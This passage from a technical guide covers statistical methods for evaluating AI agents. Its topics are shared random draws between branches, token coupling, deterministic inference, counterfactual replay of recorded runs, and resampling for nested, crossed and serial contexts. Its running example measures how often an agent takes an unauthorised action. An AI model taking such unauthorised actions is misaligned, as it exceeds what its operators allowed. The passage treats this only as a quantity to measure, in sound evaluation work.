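| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.6 (39.6 to 49.6) | 26.3 (21.3 to 31.3) | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.3 (77.1 to 85.8) | 63.3 (55.4 to 71.3) | 17.9 (11.7 to 24.2) |

The intervals for Llama's two scores overlap, but the interval for their difference excludes zero. Pairing explains only a small part of this. If the scores were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6.4 points instead of 5.8, and the interval would still exclude zero.

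Pairing narrows the margin from about 9.1 points to 6.3 for Claude but widens it from 7.1 to 8.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. The widening implies that GPT-4.1-mini tended to do worse with the transcript in families where it did well live. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance because scores on the same questions are usually positively correlated. When the correlation is negative, the paired interval is wider but still correct, because both scores come from the same families.

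Shared draws also make it possible to compare differences. Llama did 7.5 points better live and GPT-4o did 15.4 points worse, so the effects differ by 22.9 points. Subtracting one effect from the other in each replicate would give an interval for that difference. Separate draws for each model would lose any correlation between the effects.

Xu and colleagues caution that their intervals describe variation across the families they constructed and don't guarantee performance in real use. The percentile intervals are probably slightly too narrow because there are only 20 families.

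## Running both branches on the same random numbers

Pairing the arms by context removes much of the variation between contexts, but each rollout still makes its own random draws. In any one context, the original arm may look worse partly because of unlucky draws. Common random numbers reduce this noise by using the same draws in both branches, so the branches differ only because of the change under study. The technique comes from simulation research, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) cites 1992 work on it by Glasserman and Yao.

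### One context with rates of 40% and 26%

Suppose an agent in one context takes an unauthorised action with probability 0.40 in the original arm and 0.26 in the changed arm. The evaluator pairs one rollout from each arm and subtracts the changed score from the original score. If the two rollouts make separate draws, the variance of this difference is

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.432

Suppose the computer draws a single number *u* between 0 and 1 for each pair, and the action occurs in a branch whenever *u* is below that branch's rate.

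| Value of *u* | Original score | Changed score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.26 to 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each branch keeps its own rate, so the average difference is still 0.14. But the difference within a pair is now 1 with probability 0.14 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.120. About 28 pairs with shared draws are as precise as 100 with separate draws.

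The covariance of the two scores is 0.26 − 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.156, and the saving is twice that, or 0.312. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for two models that answer the same prompts. The covariance can also be negative. If the action occurred in the changed branch when *u* was above 0.74 instead of below 0.26, both rates would stay the same but the variance would rise to 0.640.

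*Cord* (2026) proves that sharing random numbers can't increase the variance of the difference between two branches' scores when both branches draw their settings independently from the same distribution. This guarantee doesn't apply to an evaluator who compares two fixed conditions. A small change to the context will usually leave the scores positively correlated, but the evaluator has to check that it does.

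Shared draws remove only rollout noise, not the variation in the true effect between contexts. In the ten-context example, the variance of the effect is about 0.040 and the rollout noise in one pair is about 0.224. Based on the calculation above and each context's observed rates, sharing could lower that noise to about 0.071 at best. With ten rollouts per arm, the standard errors of the difference would be as follows.

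| What the conclusion covers | Separate draws | Shared draws, best case | No rollout noise at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| These ten contexts | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0 |
| The whole log | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.063 |

Sharing draws therefore helps much more with a claim about these ten contexts than with a claim about the log. It also lowers the best number of rollouts per arm. If a context uses as much of the budget as 20 rollouts, that number falls from seven or eight to about four, and the evaluator can use the savings to add contexts.

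### From one random number to a whole text

A real rollout involves thousands of draws, one for each token. There are two common ways to turn random numbers into tokens. Inverse-transform sampling lines up all possible tokens between 0 and 1, gives each a segment as long as its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the random number *u*. Gumbel-max sampling adds separate Gumbel-distributed noise to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. PyTorch's default sampler works this way, according to Benz and colleagues.

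Both methods reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, but they differ in how often two branches with slightly different probabilities choose the same token. Here is an invented example of inverse-transform sampling with three tokens:

| Token | Original probability | Original segment | Changed probability | Changed segment | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
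| B | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 |

The branches agree when *u* falls in an overlap, which happens 60% of the time. Token B has the same probability in both branches, but its segment moved because token A's segment shrank. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, gives the general formula:

agreement = Σᵢ max(0, min(*P*ᵢ, *Q*ᵢ) − max(*P*ᵢ₋₁, *Q*ᵢ₋₁))

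where *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the upper ends of token *i*'s segment in the two branches.

The highest agreement rate any method can reach is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two branches' probabilities, which here is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, or 80%. This limit equals one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Maximal coupling reaches the limit by giving both branches the same token, drawn from the overlap of the two distributions, 80% of the time. Gumbel-max sampling gives 75% in this example. It does better than inverse-transform sampling because each token has its own noise, so moving probability from A to C leaves B's score unchanged.

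Mahale tested inverse-transform sampling and maximal coupling on synthetic distributions. At a total variation distance of 0.18, maximal coupling made the branches agree 82% of the time for every vocabulary size. Under inverse-transform sampling, agreement fell from 63% with 32 tokens to 0.4% with 100,000. Sorting the tokens by probability, which can put them in a different order in each branch, lowered agreement from 41% to 9% in one test but raised it from 63% to 77% in another. Mahale warns that only the 82% is general and that the other figures should not be read as estimates for a real model. Maximal coupling requires both branches' probabilities at every draw, which takes an extra model computation per step.

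Even with a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, two branches have only a 37% chance of writing the same 100 tokens. After the first difference, the model computes its probabilities from two different texts, so the same random number may select unrelated words. If one branch has written an extra word, the branches also use the same random number at different points in the sentence.

In an agent, a badly designed random number generator makes this worse. If each call takes the next number in a stream, one extra tool call in one branch shifts every later draw. Mahale therefore recommends computing each draw only from the run's identifier, the step and the rollout number. The two branches then use the same numbers again at the start of each step, although their contexts may have diverged too far for this to help much.

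Benz and colleagues measured the benefit on Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters, which they told to answer multiple-choice computer science questions with only a letter. Shared draws needed 40% fewer samples than separate ones to reach the same estimation error. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones. They report similar patterns on mathematics and programming problems.

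An agent's two branches start with the same model and nearly the same text, which helps shared random numbers correlate their outcomes, but the correlation may weaken if the branches run for dozens of steps. A pilot can show how much remains. Within each context, the evaluator compares the variance of the paired differences with the sum of the two arms' variances. If they are about equal, sharing hasn't reduced the variance of the difference, though it hasn't biased the average difference either.

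### Getting the same output twice

Shared draws work best if the same context and the same random numbers always produce the same output. On many servers they don't, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem mainly to batching, where a server processes several users' requests together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. That order is affected by the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. A tiny difference in the result can then change which token the model picks.

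According to Mahale, the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different completions, which first diverged at the 103rd token. Batch-invariant kernels are low-level programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. Mahale requires batch invariance for replay, along with the same hardware and software versions.

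LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, implements seeded sampling. Its deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request and computes the Gumbel noise from that seed, so sampling is repeatable even above temperature zero. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and at the time it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

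Evaluators who use a hosted model may not be able to run both branches on the same random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four comparable calls reproduced the earlier output. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did. The hosted sample is small, and they couldn't rule out that the provider ignored the seed.

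To check the setup, the evaluator can run both branches from the same unchanged context with shared draws. Every pair should match exactly. If some don't, shared draws can still reduce noise, because a server that doesn't reproduce outputs exactly weakens the correlation between branches without biasing their average difference. But when the evaluator replays a recorded run, the server's own variation can look like an effect of the change. Mahale advises measuring how much unchanged replays differ and reporting no effect smaller than that.

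### When fixed noise changes the question

In the cases so far, sharing draws has only made the same estimate more precise. When the draws come from a recorded run, sharing them can also change what the evaluator is estimating, which matters for studies of which step in a run caused its outcome.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates a step's effect by redrawing the action at that step, letting the agent continue, and comparing the average outcome with the recorded one. But the agent also redraws every later action, so an early step with no influence on the outcome can appear important because replaying from it gives the decisive step another chance to go differently. Shah suggested common random numbers as a way to isolate a step's own effect, but considered them hard to apply once the branches' contexts diverge.

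Mahale separates two estimands. Let *y* be the recorded outcome, and *Y* the outcome after redrawing the action at step *k*:

redrawn effect = E[*Y* with new noise at every later step] − *y*

fixed-noise effect = E[*Y* with the recorded noise at every later step] − *y*

Mahale compares them on an artificial chain of four steps that each produce a 0 or a 1. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are coin flips. Step 4 copies step 2 with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, so step 2 largely determines it and steps 1 and 3 have no effect. In the recorded run, steps 2 and 4 were both 1, so the outcome was 1.

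If the evaluator redraws everything from either step 1 or step 2 onwards, step 2 becomes a coin flip again and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Both steps therefore have a redrawn effect of −0.5, even though step 1 does nothing. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal for every possible recorded run of this chain, so more rollouts can't separate them.

With the recorded noise held fixed, redrawing step 1 changes nothing later on, so its effect is exactly zero. Redrawing step 2 still changes step 4, which copies it, so the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the effect is −0.5.

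| Step | Role | Redrawn effect | Fixed-noise effect | Difference from a fresh unchanged arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3 | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Carries out step 2's choice | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

But a step can have a fixed-noise effect of zero without being inert. In about one run in ten, the recorded noise makes step 4 do the opposite of step 2. One of them is then always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever step 2 does, and step 2 has an effect of exactly zero even though it is the decisive step. If the evaluator instead held step 4's action at its recorded value, redrawing step 2 would change the average outcome by 0.25.

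The cancellation is exact only because steps 2 and 4 count equally towards the outcome. When Mahale gave them unequal weights, no exact zeros occurred. It is unknown how often real agents come close to such a cancellation.

Shah avoids the problem with redrawn effects by choosing the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. This rule selected step 4 in all 60 simulated runs of the chain, while step 2 had the largest fixed-noise effect in 52 of them. Mahale doesn't consider either answer wrong. Shah's rule finds the point after which the outcome was settled, and the fixed-noise effect shows which step's own action made the difference.

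The last column of the table shows a third approach, which follows from the same chain but isn't one of Mahale's estimands. The evaluator runs a fresh unchanged arm that keeps the recorded action at the step in question and redraws everything later, then compares it with an arm that redraws that action too. For step 1, both arms average 0.5, so the effect is zero. For step 2, the unchanged arm averages 0.95 and the other 0.5. This comparison also detects the effect of step 2 in the one run in ten where the fixed-noise effect is zero. It doesn't require replaying old noise, but it measures a decision's average effect, so it can't explain why a particular run ended as it did.

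### New draws or a recorded run's draws

Sharing new draws between two branches changes only which rollouts form a pair. Benz and colleagues point out that each model's outputs keep the same distribution. The expected difference between the two average scores therefore stays the same, and only its variance changes.

This doesn't hold for statistics that count pairs. In the context with rates of 0.40 and 0.26, the share of pairs in which only the original rollout contains an unauthorised action is 0.40 × 0.74 ≈ 30% with separate draws, but 14% with shared draws. Benz and colleagues found a similar effect when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to 500 questions. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself when draws were separate, but ranked first alone when they were shared. An evaluator who reports how often one branch beats the other should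 therefore state whether the branches shared draws.

Replaying a recorded run instead fixes the random draws at the values they took. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train agents in simulated environments. Branches that share the recorded environmental noise differ only in the agent's action, whereas independent branches also differ in their noise. If nobody recorded the noise, a model has to infer it from what happened.

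The rates of unauthorised action in the two branches may not determine whether an action in a recorded rollout from the original branch would still have occurred without the sentence. Suppose the rates are 40% in the original branch and 26% in the changed one. If the action occurs in each branch when the shared random number *u* is below that branch's rate, the probability that it would still have occurred is 0.26/0.40 = 65%. If the original branch follows the same rule but the action occurs in the changed branch when *u* is above 0.74, the probability is zero. Both rules produce the same two rates, so no number of rollouts can show which is correct.

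In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) show the same ambiguity in a small decision problem. One transition normally has probability 0.6. Given a recorded run, its counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the causal model, and a Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. They recommend computing bounds over all compatible models. In this example, adding two assumptions about how outcomes respond to a change narrows the bounds to exactly 0.6, but the data can't confirm those assumptions.

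Kim and colleagues can choose any compatible model, whereas an evaluator explaining a particular run cannot, because they use the counterfactual only as a baseline to reduce noise in training. Recording the sampler's draws determines what that sampler would have done, but another sampler with the same probabilities might have given a different answer. New shared draws are the better choice for most comparisons between arms.

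### Analysing linked rollouts

If rollout 3 in the original arm uses the same draws as rollout 3 in the changed arm, the two are linked, and the analysis has to keep them together. Resampling whole contexts does this automatically. For a claim about only these ten contexts, resampling within a context should draw linked pairs instead of sampling each arm separately. The permutation test should likewise swap labels at random within each pair, because shuffling labels across all 20 rollouts would break the links.

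The standard error for these ten contexts must also come from the paired differences. Adding the two arms' variances, which gave 0.047, ignores the covariance between the arms. In the best case, this would overstate the standard error by about three quarters.

Pairing rollouts by number is now meaningful, so McNemar's test is a reasonable choice for these ten contexts. If sharing random numbers worked perfectly in the example, 14 pairs would have an unauthorised action only in the original rollout and none only in the changed rollout, giving an exact p-value of about 0.0001. For a claim about the log, the paired *t*-test would still give a p-value of 0.11 if the observed rates stayed the same.

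The draws should be the same across arms but different across rollouts and contexts. If every context used the same seed, one unlucky sequence of tool failures could affect all of them, and the contexts would no longer be independent. For example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp used one fixed seed for 24 saved states, and the live runs produced only four distinct results, each shared by states from six different task domains. Resampling by context would not account for this dependence. To avoid it, the software can compute each seed from the context, the rollout number and the step, but not the arm.

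## When the contexts are themselves related

The methods so far have treated the ten contexts as independent draws from a large log, but contexts are often related. They are nested when an evaluator saves several decisions from the same run, crossed when the evaluator uses the same few judges or trained models for every context, and serial when the evaluator saves them at regular intervals in a single long run, such as every tenth step. Each structure needs its own form of resampling.

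### Contexts cut from the same run

In a nested structure, each context belongs to one larger group. Suppose the ten contexts came from four source runs:

```
source run A: contexts 1, 2, 3    each with 10 rollouts per arm
source run B: contexts 4, 5       each with 10 rollouts per arm
source run C: contexts 6, 7, 8    each with 10 rollouts per arm
source run D: contexts 9, 10      each with 10 rollouts per arm
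```

Contexts 1, 2 and 3 share a task, a set of files and everything the agent did before the first of them, so their rates are probably similar. The same problem arises when an evaluator writes several variants of one scenario, or saves a new context partway through a rollout and runs more rollouts from there. In the second case, the new context belongs to the same group as the context the original rollout started from.

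The remedy is to resample the highest level whose members the evaluator can treat as independent. Here, that means drawing four source runs with replacement and keeping all their contexts and rollouts in both arms. If all four runs attempted the same task and the conclusion should cover other tasks, the source run would be too low a level to resample.

The price is high. The table applies the clustered formula from earlier sections, with its correction for few groups, to both choices of unit.

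| Independent unit | Number of units | Standard error, original arm | Standard error, difference | *t* multiplier | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 10 | 0.126 | 0.079 | 2.26 | −4 to 32 |
| Source run | 4 | 0.223 | 0.071 | 3.18 | −8 to 36 |

The interval for the original arm's rate would now be 40% plus or minus 71 points, which covers every possible rate. Its 100 rollouts are equivalent to about five independent ones, compared with 15 when contexts are the unit. The standard error of the difference happens to fall slightly, but the interval still widens because the multiplier rises. An evaluator shouldn't choose the grouping level by checking which one gives the larger standard error, because with four groups that comparison is mostly noise.

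A sign-flip test has to reverse the signs of the differences for all contexts from one run together. Four runs allow only 16 combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value cannot go below 2/16 = 0.125, however large the effect. With ten independent contexts, the minimum would be 0.002. In the example, the differences sum to 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 in the four runs. Reversing the last sum changes nothing, so the p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Taking more contexts from the same four runs can't lower the 0.125 minimum, but two more source runs would lower it to 0.031.

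### METR's task families

METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, uses a nested bootstrap for its time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each containing 1 to 20 similar tasks. A model typically attempts each task eight times.

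METR fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the fall. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally.

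METR computes the confidence interval by drawing families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It recomputes the weights and refits the curve for each resample. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions.

Grouping by family is sound, and most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Five machine learning tasks accounted for most of the change. Eight attempts at each task can't make up for having so few long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Taken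 at face value, these figures imply an ICC of at least two thirds among attempts at the same task.

METR's bootstrap also draws tasks and attempts within the families, which adds noise that the family results already contain (see the section on resampling), so the intervals are probably somewhat too wide. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. This is fine for a single model's horizon, but a comparison of two models needs the same draws of families for both, because they attempt the same tasks.

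The bootstrap also can't reveal errors in the measurements or the model. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and its intervals don't include this noise. Resampling also couldn't have revealed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, which lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

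### Agents that talk to one another

Observations that start out independent can become related during a run. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) studied groups of eight copies of one language model that had to divide a budget, such as a $10 million community grant. Half the copies received a private brief favouring one set of priorities, and half received a different brief.

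In eight runs, the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always with a partner who had the same brief. In five other runs, they received the briefs but never talked. Before and after, every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget, and Zheng and colleagues added up the changes across five traits. In the grant scenario, the average change was 1.68 with conversation and 0.76 without.

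They treated each run as one observation and compared the 13 run averages under all 1,287 ways of dividing the runs into groups of eight and five. The p-value was 0.0008, the smallest this test can produce. The choice of unit made a large difference in a smaller experiment, where they disabled a component that extracts structured memories from the conversations. They compared three runs of interacting agents with three runs of agents that had neither briefs nor conversation. The p-value was about 0.00000006 when the 48 agents were counted as independent, but 0.10 when the six runs were, which is again the smallest value possible.

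Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents which have interacted are no longer independent. They show that a long session changes the agents' answers, but not that it makes agents in the same run more alike. The ICC within runs was −0.079 and 0.034 in the two scenarios with conversation, and 0.129 and 0.043 without. The largest design effect, 1.9, therefore came from agents that had never talked. These estimates are too uncertain to tell whether conversation makes agents in the same run more alike. By the earlier approximation for the standard error of an ICC, the estimate of 0.034 is compatible with a true value of 0.2, which would give a design effect of 2.4.

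Conversation may not be the main cause of the changed answers. In the grant scenario, agents that reasoned alone for the same number of model calls changed their answers by 1.45, and the remaining difference from agents that talked was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

If an evaluator restores a saved state with eight interacting agents and runs it to the end, the result is one rollout with eight measurements, and that rollout is nested in its context. The rollout is still the right unit because the agents read one another's messages, so their later answers may not be independent.

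### When every context meets the same judges or models

In a crossed structure, two sets of things meet in every combination. Suppose a developer trains three copies of an agent from different random seeds, and the evaluator runs each copy once from every context:

```
             copy 1    copy 2    copy 3
context 1    score     score     score
context 2    score     score     score
context 3    score     score     score
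```

Scores in the same row share a context, and scores in the same column share a copy. Neither rows nor columns are independent groups, because every row contains all three copies. The same structure arises when the same human or model judges score every context, or when every context uses the same list of random seeds.

The model from earlier sections gains one term:

score = overall mean + context effect + copy effect + noise

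Write σ_A² for the variance of the context effects, σ_B² for that of the copy effects and σ_E² for that of the noise. With *R* contexts and *C* copies, the mean of all scores has variance

σ_A²/*R* + σ_B²/*C* + σ_E²/(*RC*)

Resampling only contexts misses the middle term, which no number of contexts can reduce.

In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) analyses a method that resamples both rows and columns. It separately draws *R* rows and *C* columns, each with replacement, and keeps the cells where they meet. Each score's weight is the number of times its row was drawn multiplied by the number of times its column was drawn. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), one participant is drawn twice and one test item three times, so each of their five shared observations counts six times, for a total of 30.

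The table below gives the expected standard error of a rate under four methods. The assumed variances, σ_A² = 0.149, σ_B² = 0.020 and σ_E² = 0.089, are close to those of the original arm. The copy variance is invented.

| Design | Correct | Resample single scores | Resample contexts | Resample contexts and copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 contexts, 10 copies | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.119 | 0.132 |
| 500 contexts, 3 copies | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.070 |

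With 500 contexts, an evaluator who ignored the copies would report a standard error less than a quarter of the correct one. Owen's method comes much closer but still gives too small a figure, because three copies are too few to show how much copies vary. If the conclusion covers only these three copies, the evaluator should treat them as fixed and resample only contexts.

The method can also overstate the uncertainty. Many data sets have empty cells, such as a table of customers and the films they rated. For *N* scores in such a table, Owen compares three variances:

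true variance = (ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_E²)/*N*

resampling single scores ≈ (σ_A² + σ_B² + σ_E²)/*N*

resampling rows and columns ≈ ((ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_E²)/*N*

ν_A is the average number of scores in the same row as a given score, counting the score itself, and ν_B is the same for columns. In a data set of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, these averages were about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. Adding two to averages this large makes little difference. Resampling single ratings, however, would miss nearly all the variance that customers and films contribute.

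The noise counts about three times because each cell's weight is the product of two random numbers. If noise dominates, the standard error can be up to √3 ≈ 1.7 times too large. Owen notes that one could subtract twice the variance from resampling single scores, but the resulting variance estimate can be negative. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) studies the same approach for more than two factors, such as contexts, judges and trained copies. In a large full table with three factors, the noise counts about seven times.

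No adjustment fixes the problem completely. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data, even in a full table. An evaluator needs the whole distribution of the mean for a confidence interval, and Menzel (2017), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, proves a related limit on estimating it.

The difficulty comes from scores that are dependent but uncorrelated. Suppose half the judges are strict about payments and lenient about e-mails, and the other half are the reverse. Half the contexts involve payments and the other half involve e-mails. Every context then has the same average score across all judges, and every judge gives the same average score across all contexts, so both variances, σ_A² and σ_B², are zero. But a sample with too many payment contexts and too many judges who are strict about payments still has a mean that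 is too low.

Menzel's version of this multiplies a context's effect by a judge's effect. The error in the mean then contains the product of two normally distributed quantities, which isn't normally distributed. If the contexts or judges also have average effects of their own, however small, the error approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. A finite sample isn't always enough to tell the two cases apart. Menzel shows that, as a result, no procedure is uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size guarantees a good approximation for every process that could have produced the data.

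This problem is unlikely to matter for the original arm's rate, because contexts clearly differ in their average rates. It could matter for a difference between arms if the average effect hardly varies between contexts or judges. Menzel offers one bootstrap that becomes accurate for any one fixed process, and another that is uniformly consistent if dependence without correlation is ruled out. Combining them gives intervals that are valid in all cases but may be too wide.

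### Eight training seeds and shared documents

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine nested and crossed data in a study of branched runs. They train agents to answer questions by searching for and reading several passages. An answer scores 1 only if it is correct and the agent cites all the supporting evidence.

During training, Meng and colleagues' method returns to a saved decision and restores the state of the tools twice, creating two branches. One branch repeats the action the agent chose, and the other takes an alternative that a separate procedure draws from the history up to that point, without seeing the chosen action or its outcome. The same frozen version of the agent finishes both branches using shared random draws, and the difference in final scores estimates the value of the chosen action. In almost 40,000 test restorations,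 they found no mismatch in the fields they checked.

Replaying every decision would be too expensive, so a predictor first estimates each action's value, *d*. The software then replays the action with a known probability *q*. If it does, and the branches differ by *D*, the estimate becomes

*d* + (*D* − *d*)/*q*

If it doesn't, the estimate stays at *d*. Dividing by *q* compensates for the decisions that were never replayed, so the estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is biased. However, it occasionally produces a very large correction when *q* is small.

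Meng and colleagues compared training methods by running each one with eight random seeds. For each seed, every method used the same starting weights and data order. All the resulting agents answered the same 7,405 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, and agents trained for the MuSiQue benchmark answered its 2,417 questions, so seeds and questions are crossed. Meng and colleagues also grouped questions linked by shared source documents and treated each group as one unit.

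Each bootstrap replicate draws eight seeds and, independently, as many document groups as the data contain. The weight of each paired difference between two methods is the number of times its seed was drawn multiplied by the number of times its group was drawn. The replicate's effect is the weighted sum of the differences divided by the sum of the weights, which allows for groups of unequal size. Intervals come from 10,000 replicates.

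The p-values come from a sign-flip test on the eight seeds' average differences, with all 256 combinations of signs. Effects are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | New method compared with | Effect | 95% interval | p-value | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Training without replays | 4.88 | 3.99 to 5.76 | 0.0078 | 0.047 |
| HotpotQA | Training with equal access to replays | 4.19 | 2.87 to 5.58 | 0.0078 | 0.047 |
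| MuSiQue | Training without replays | 5.80 | 4.26 to 7.41 | 0.0078 | 0.047 |
| MuSiQue | Training with equal access to replays | 3.86 | 2.63 to 5.13 | 0.0078 | 0.047 |
| HotpotQA | Same data, a single update | 0.12 | −0.17 to 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| MuSiQue | Same data, a single update | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

In each of the first four comparisons, the new method did better on all eight seeds, which gives the smallest possible p-value, 2/256 = 0.0078. Holm's correction for six comparisons multiplies the first of these p-values by six, giving 0.047. An adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it, so the other three also become 0.047.

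These results are only just significant, but their p-values could not have been any lower. With seven seeds, the smallest possible p-value would have been 2/128, or 0.094 after the correction. With eight seeds and seven comparisons, it would have been 0.055 after the correction. Adding thousands of questions would not have changed either figure.

The sign-flip test checks whether the advantage would hold for new training seeds on the same questions. The published intervals also account for new questions, but with only eight seeds they may be too narrow. For the 4.19-point effect, an ordinary *t* interval calculated from the eight published seed differences runs from 2.6 to 5.8. This is wider than the published interval, even though it doesn't account for new questions. On MuSiQue, which has a third as many questions, the published interval for the same comparison is wider than the *t* interval.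 All of these intervals exclude zero, so the advantage on these benchmarks is convincing for this base model. The single-update comparisons don't establish any advantage.

### Successive steps of one long run

In a serial structure, the contexts have an order, and neighbours are more alike than distant ones:

```
start → step 10 → step 20 → step 30 → ... → end
        context 1  context 2  context 3
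```

Consecutive contexts share most of their history. Their rollouts also cover overlapping parts of the task. A rollout from step 10 normally continues past steps 20 and 30, so an unauthorised action late in the task can count against the contexts at all three steps.

Suppose an evaluator saves 200 contexts from one run, and the correlation between two contexts' rates is φ for neighbours, φ² for contexts two apart, and so on. The 200 contexts then carry about as much information about the average rate as

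200 × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. If φ is 0.8, this is about 22.

Drawing single contexts would destroy the order and, with it, the correlation. The moving block bootstrap, which Künsch introduced in 1989, draws stretches of consecutive contexts instead:

1. Choose a block length, *L*.
2. List every stretch of *L* consecutive contexts. These overlap, so 200 contexts contain 181 blocks of length 20.
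3. Draw blocks with replacement and join them until the new series is as long as the original.
4. Keep all rollouts in both arms for every context drawn, compute the statistic, and repeat.

The new series preserves the correlation within blocks but breaks it wherever two blocks meet. Short blocks break it too often, while long blocks leave too few distinct pieces to resample. The table below shows the effect for the 200 contexts with a φ of 0.8.

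| Block length | Separate blocks that fit in the series | Expected bootstrap standard error, as a share of the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 33% |
| 5 | 40 | 62% |
| 20 | 10 | 83% |
| 50 | 4 | 79% |

For the variance of a mean, the best block length grows with the cube root of the number of contexts, *n*. With this pattern of correlation, it is approximately

*L* = (1.5*n*)^(1/3) × (2φ/(1 − φ²))^(2/3)

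This gives about 18 here, and the standard error is still too small. The evaluator has to estimate φ from the same data, so it is sensible to try several lengths and report how much the result changes.

Politis and Romano's stationary bootstrap, from 1994, makes the block length random. After each context, the method takes the next one in the series with probability 1 − *p* or jumps to a random place in the series with probability *p*. After the last context, it continues from the first. The evaluator still has to choose the average block length, 1/*p*, but the results usually depend less sharply on that choice than on the choice of a fixed block length. Because the block lengths vary, blocks don't always meet at the same positions in the resampled series, as they do in the moving block bootstrap.

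Both methods assume that the original series is stationary, meaning that its average and its pattern of correlation stay the same throughout. Agent runs often violate this assumption, because early steps may gather information and later ones act on it. Suppose the ten contexts in the example were successive steps of one run, in the order listed. The rate in the original arm would then fall steadily from 100% to zero. The moving block bootstrap would give a standard error of 0.119 with a block length of one, 0.158 with two and 0.169 with five. With a length of ten, the standard error would be zero, because there is only one possible block. None of these figures is meaningful, because the series has no stable average.

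Data from a single run cannot support claims about other runs, even if the series is long and stationary. Every context in the series shares the run's task, its early decisions and any mistake the agent made at the start. If these raise the rate by 20 points throughout the run, resampling blocks cannot reveal the shift because every block contains it. The sample size is one run, so there is no way to estimate from it how much runs differ.

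An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond a single run needs several independent runs, and can then resample whole runs, keeping each run's contexts in order. This preserves the correlation between steps without requiring a block length or a stationary series. But the number of runs limits the precision, and with four runs the smallest p-value the sign-flip test can give is again 0.125.
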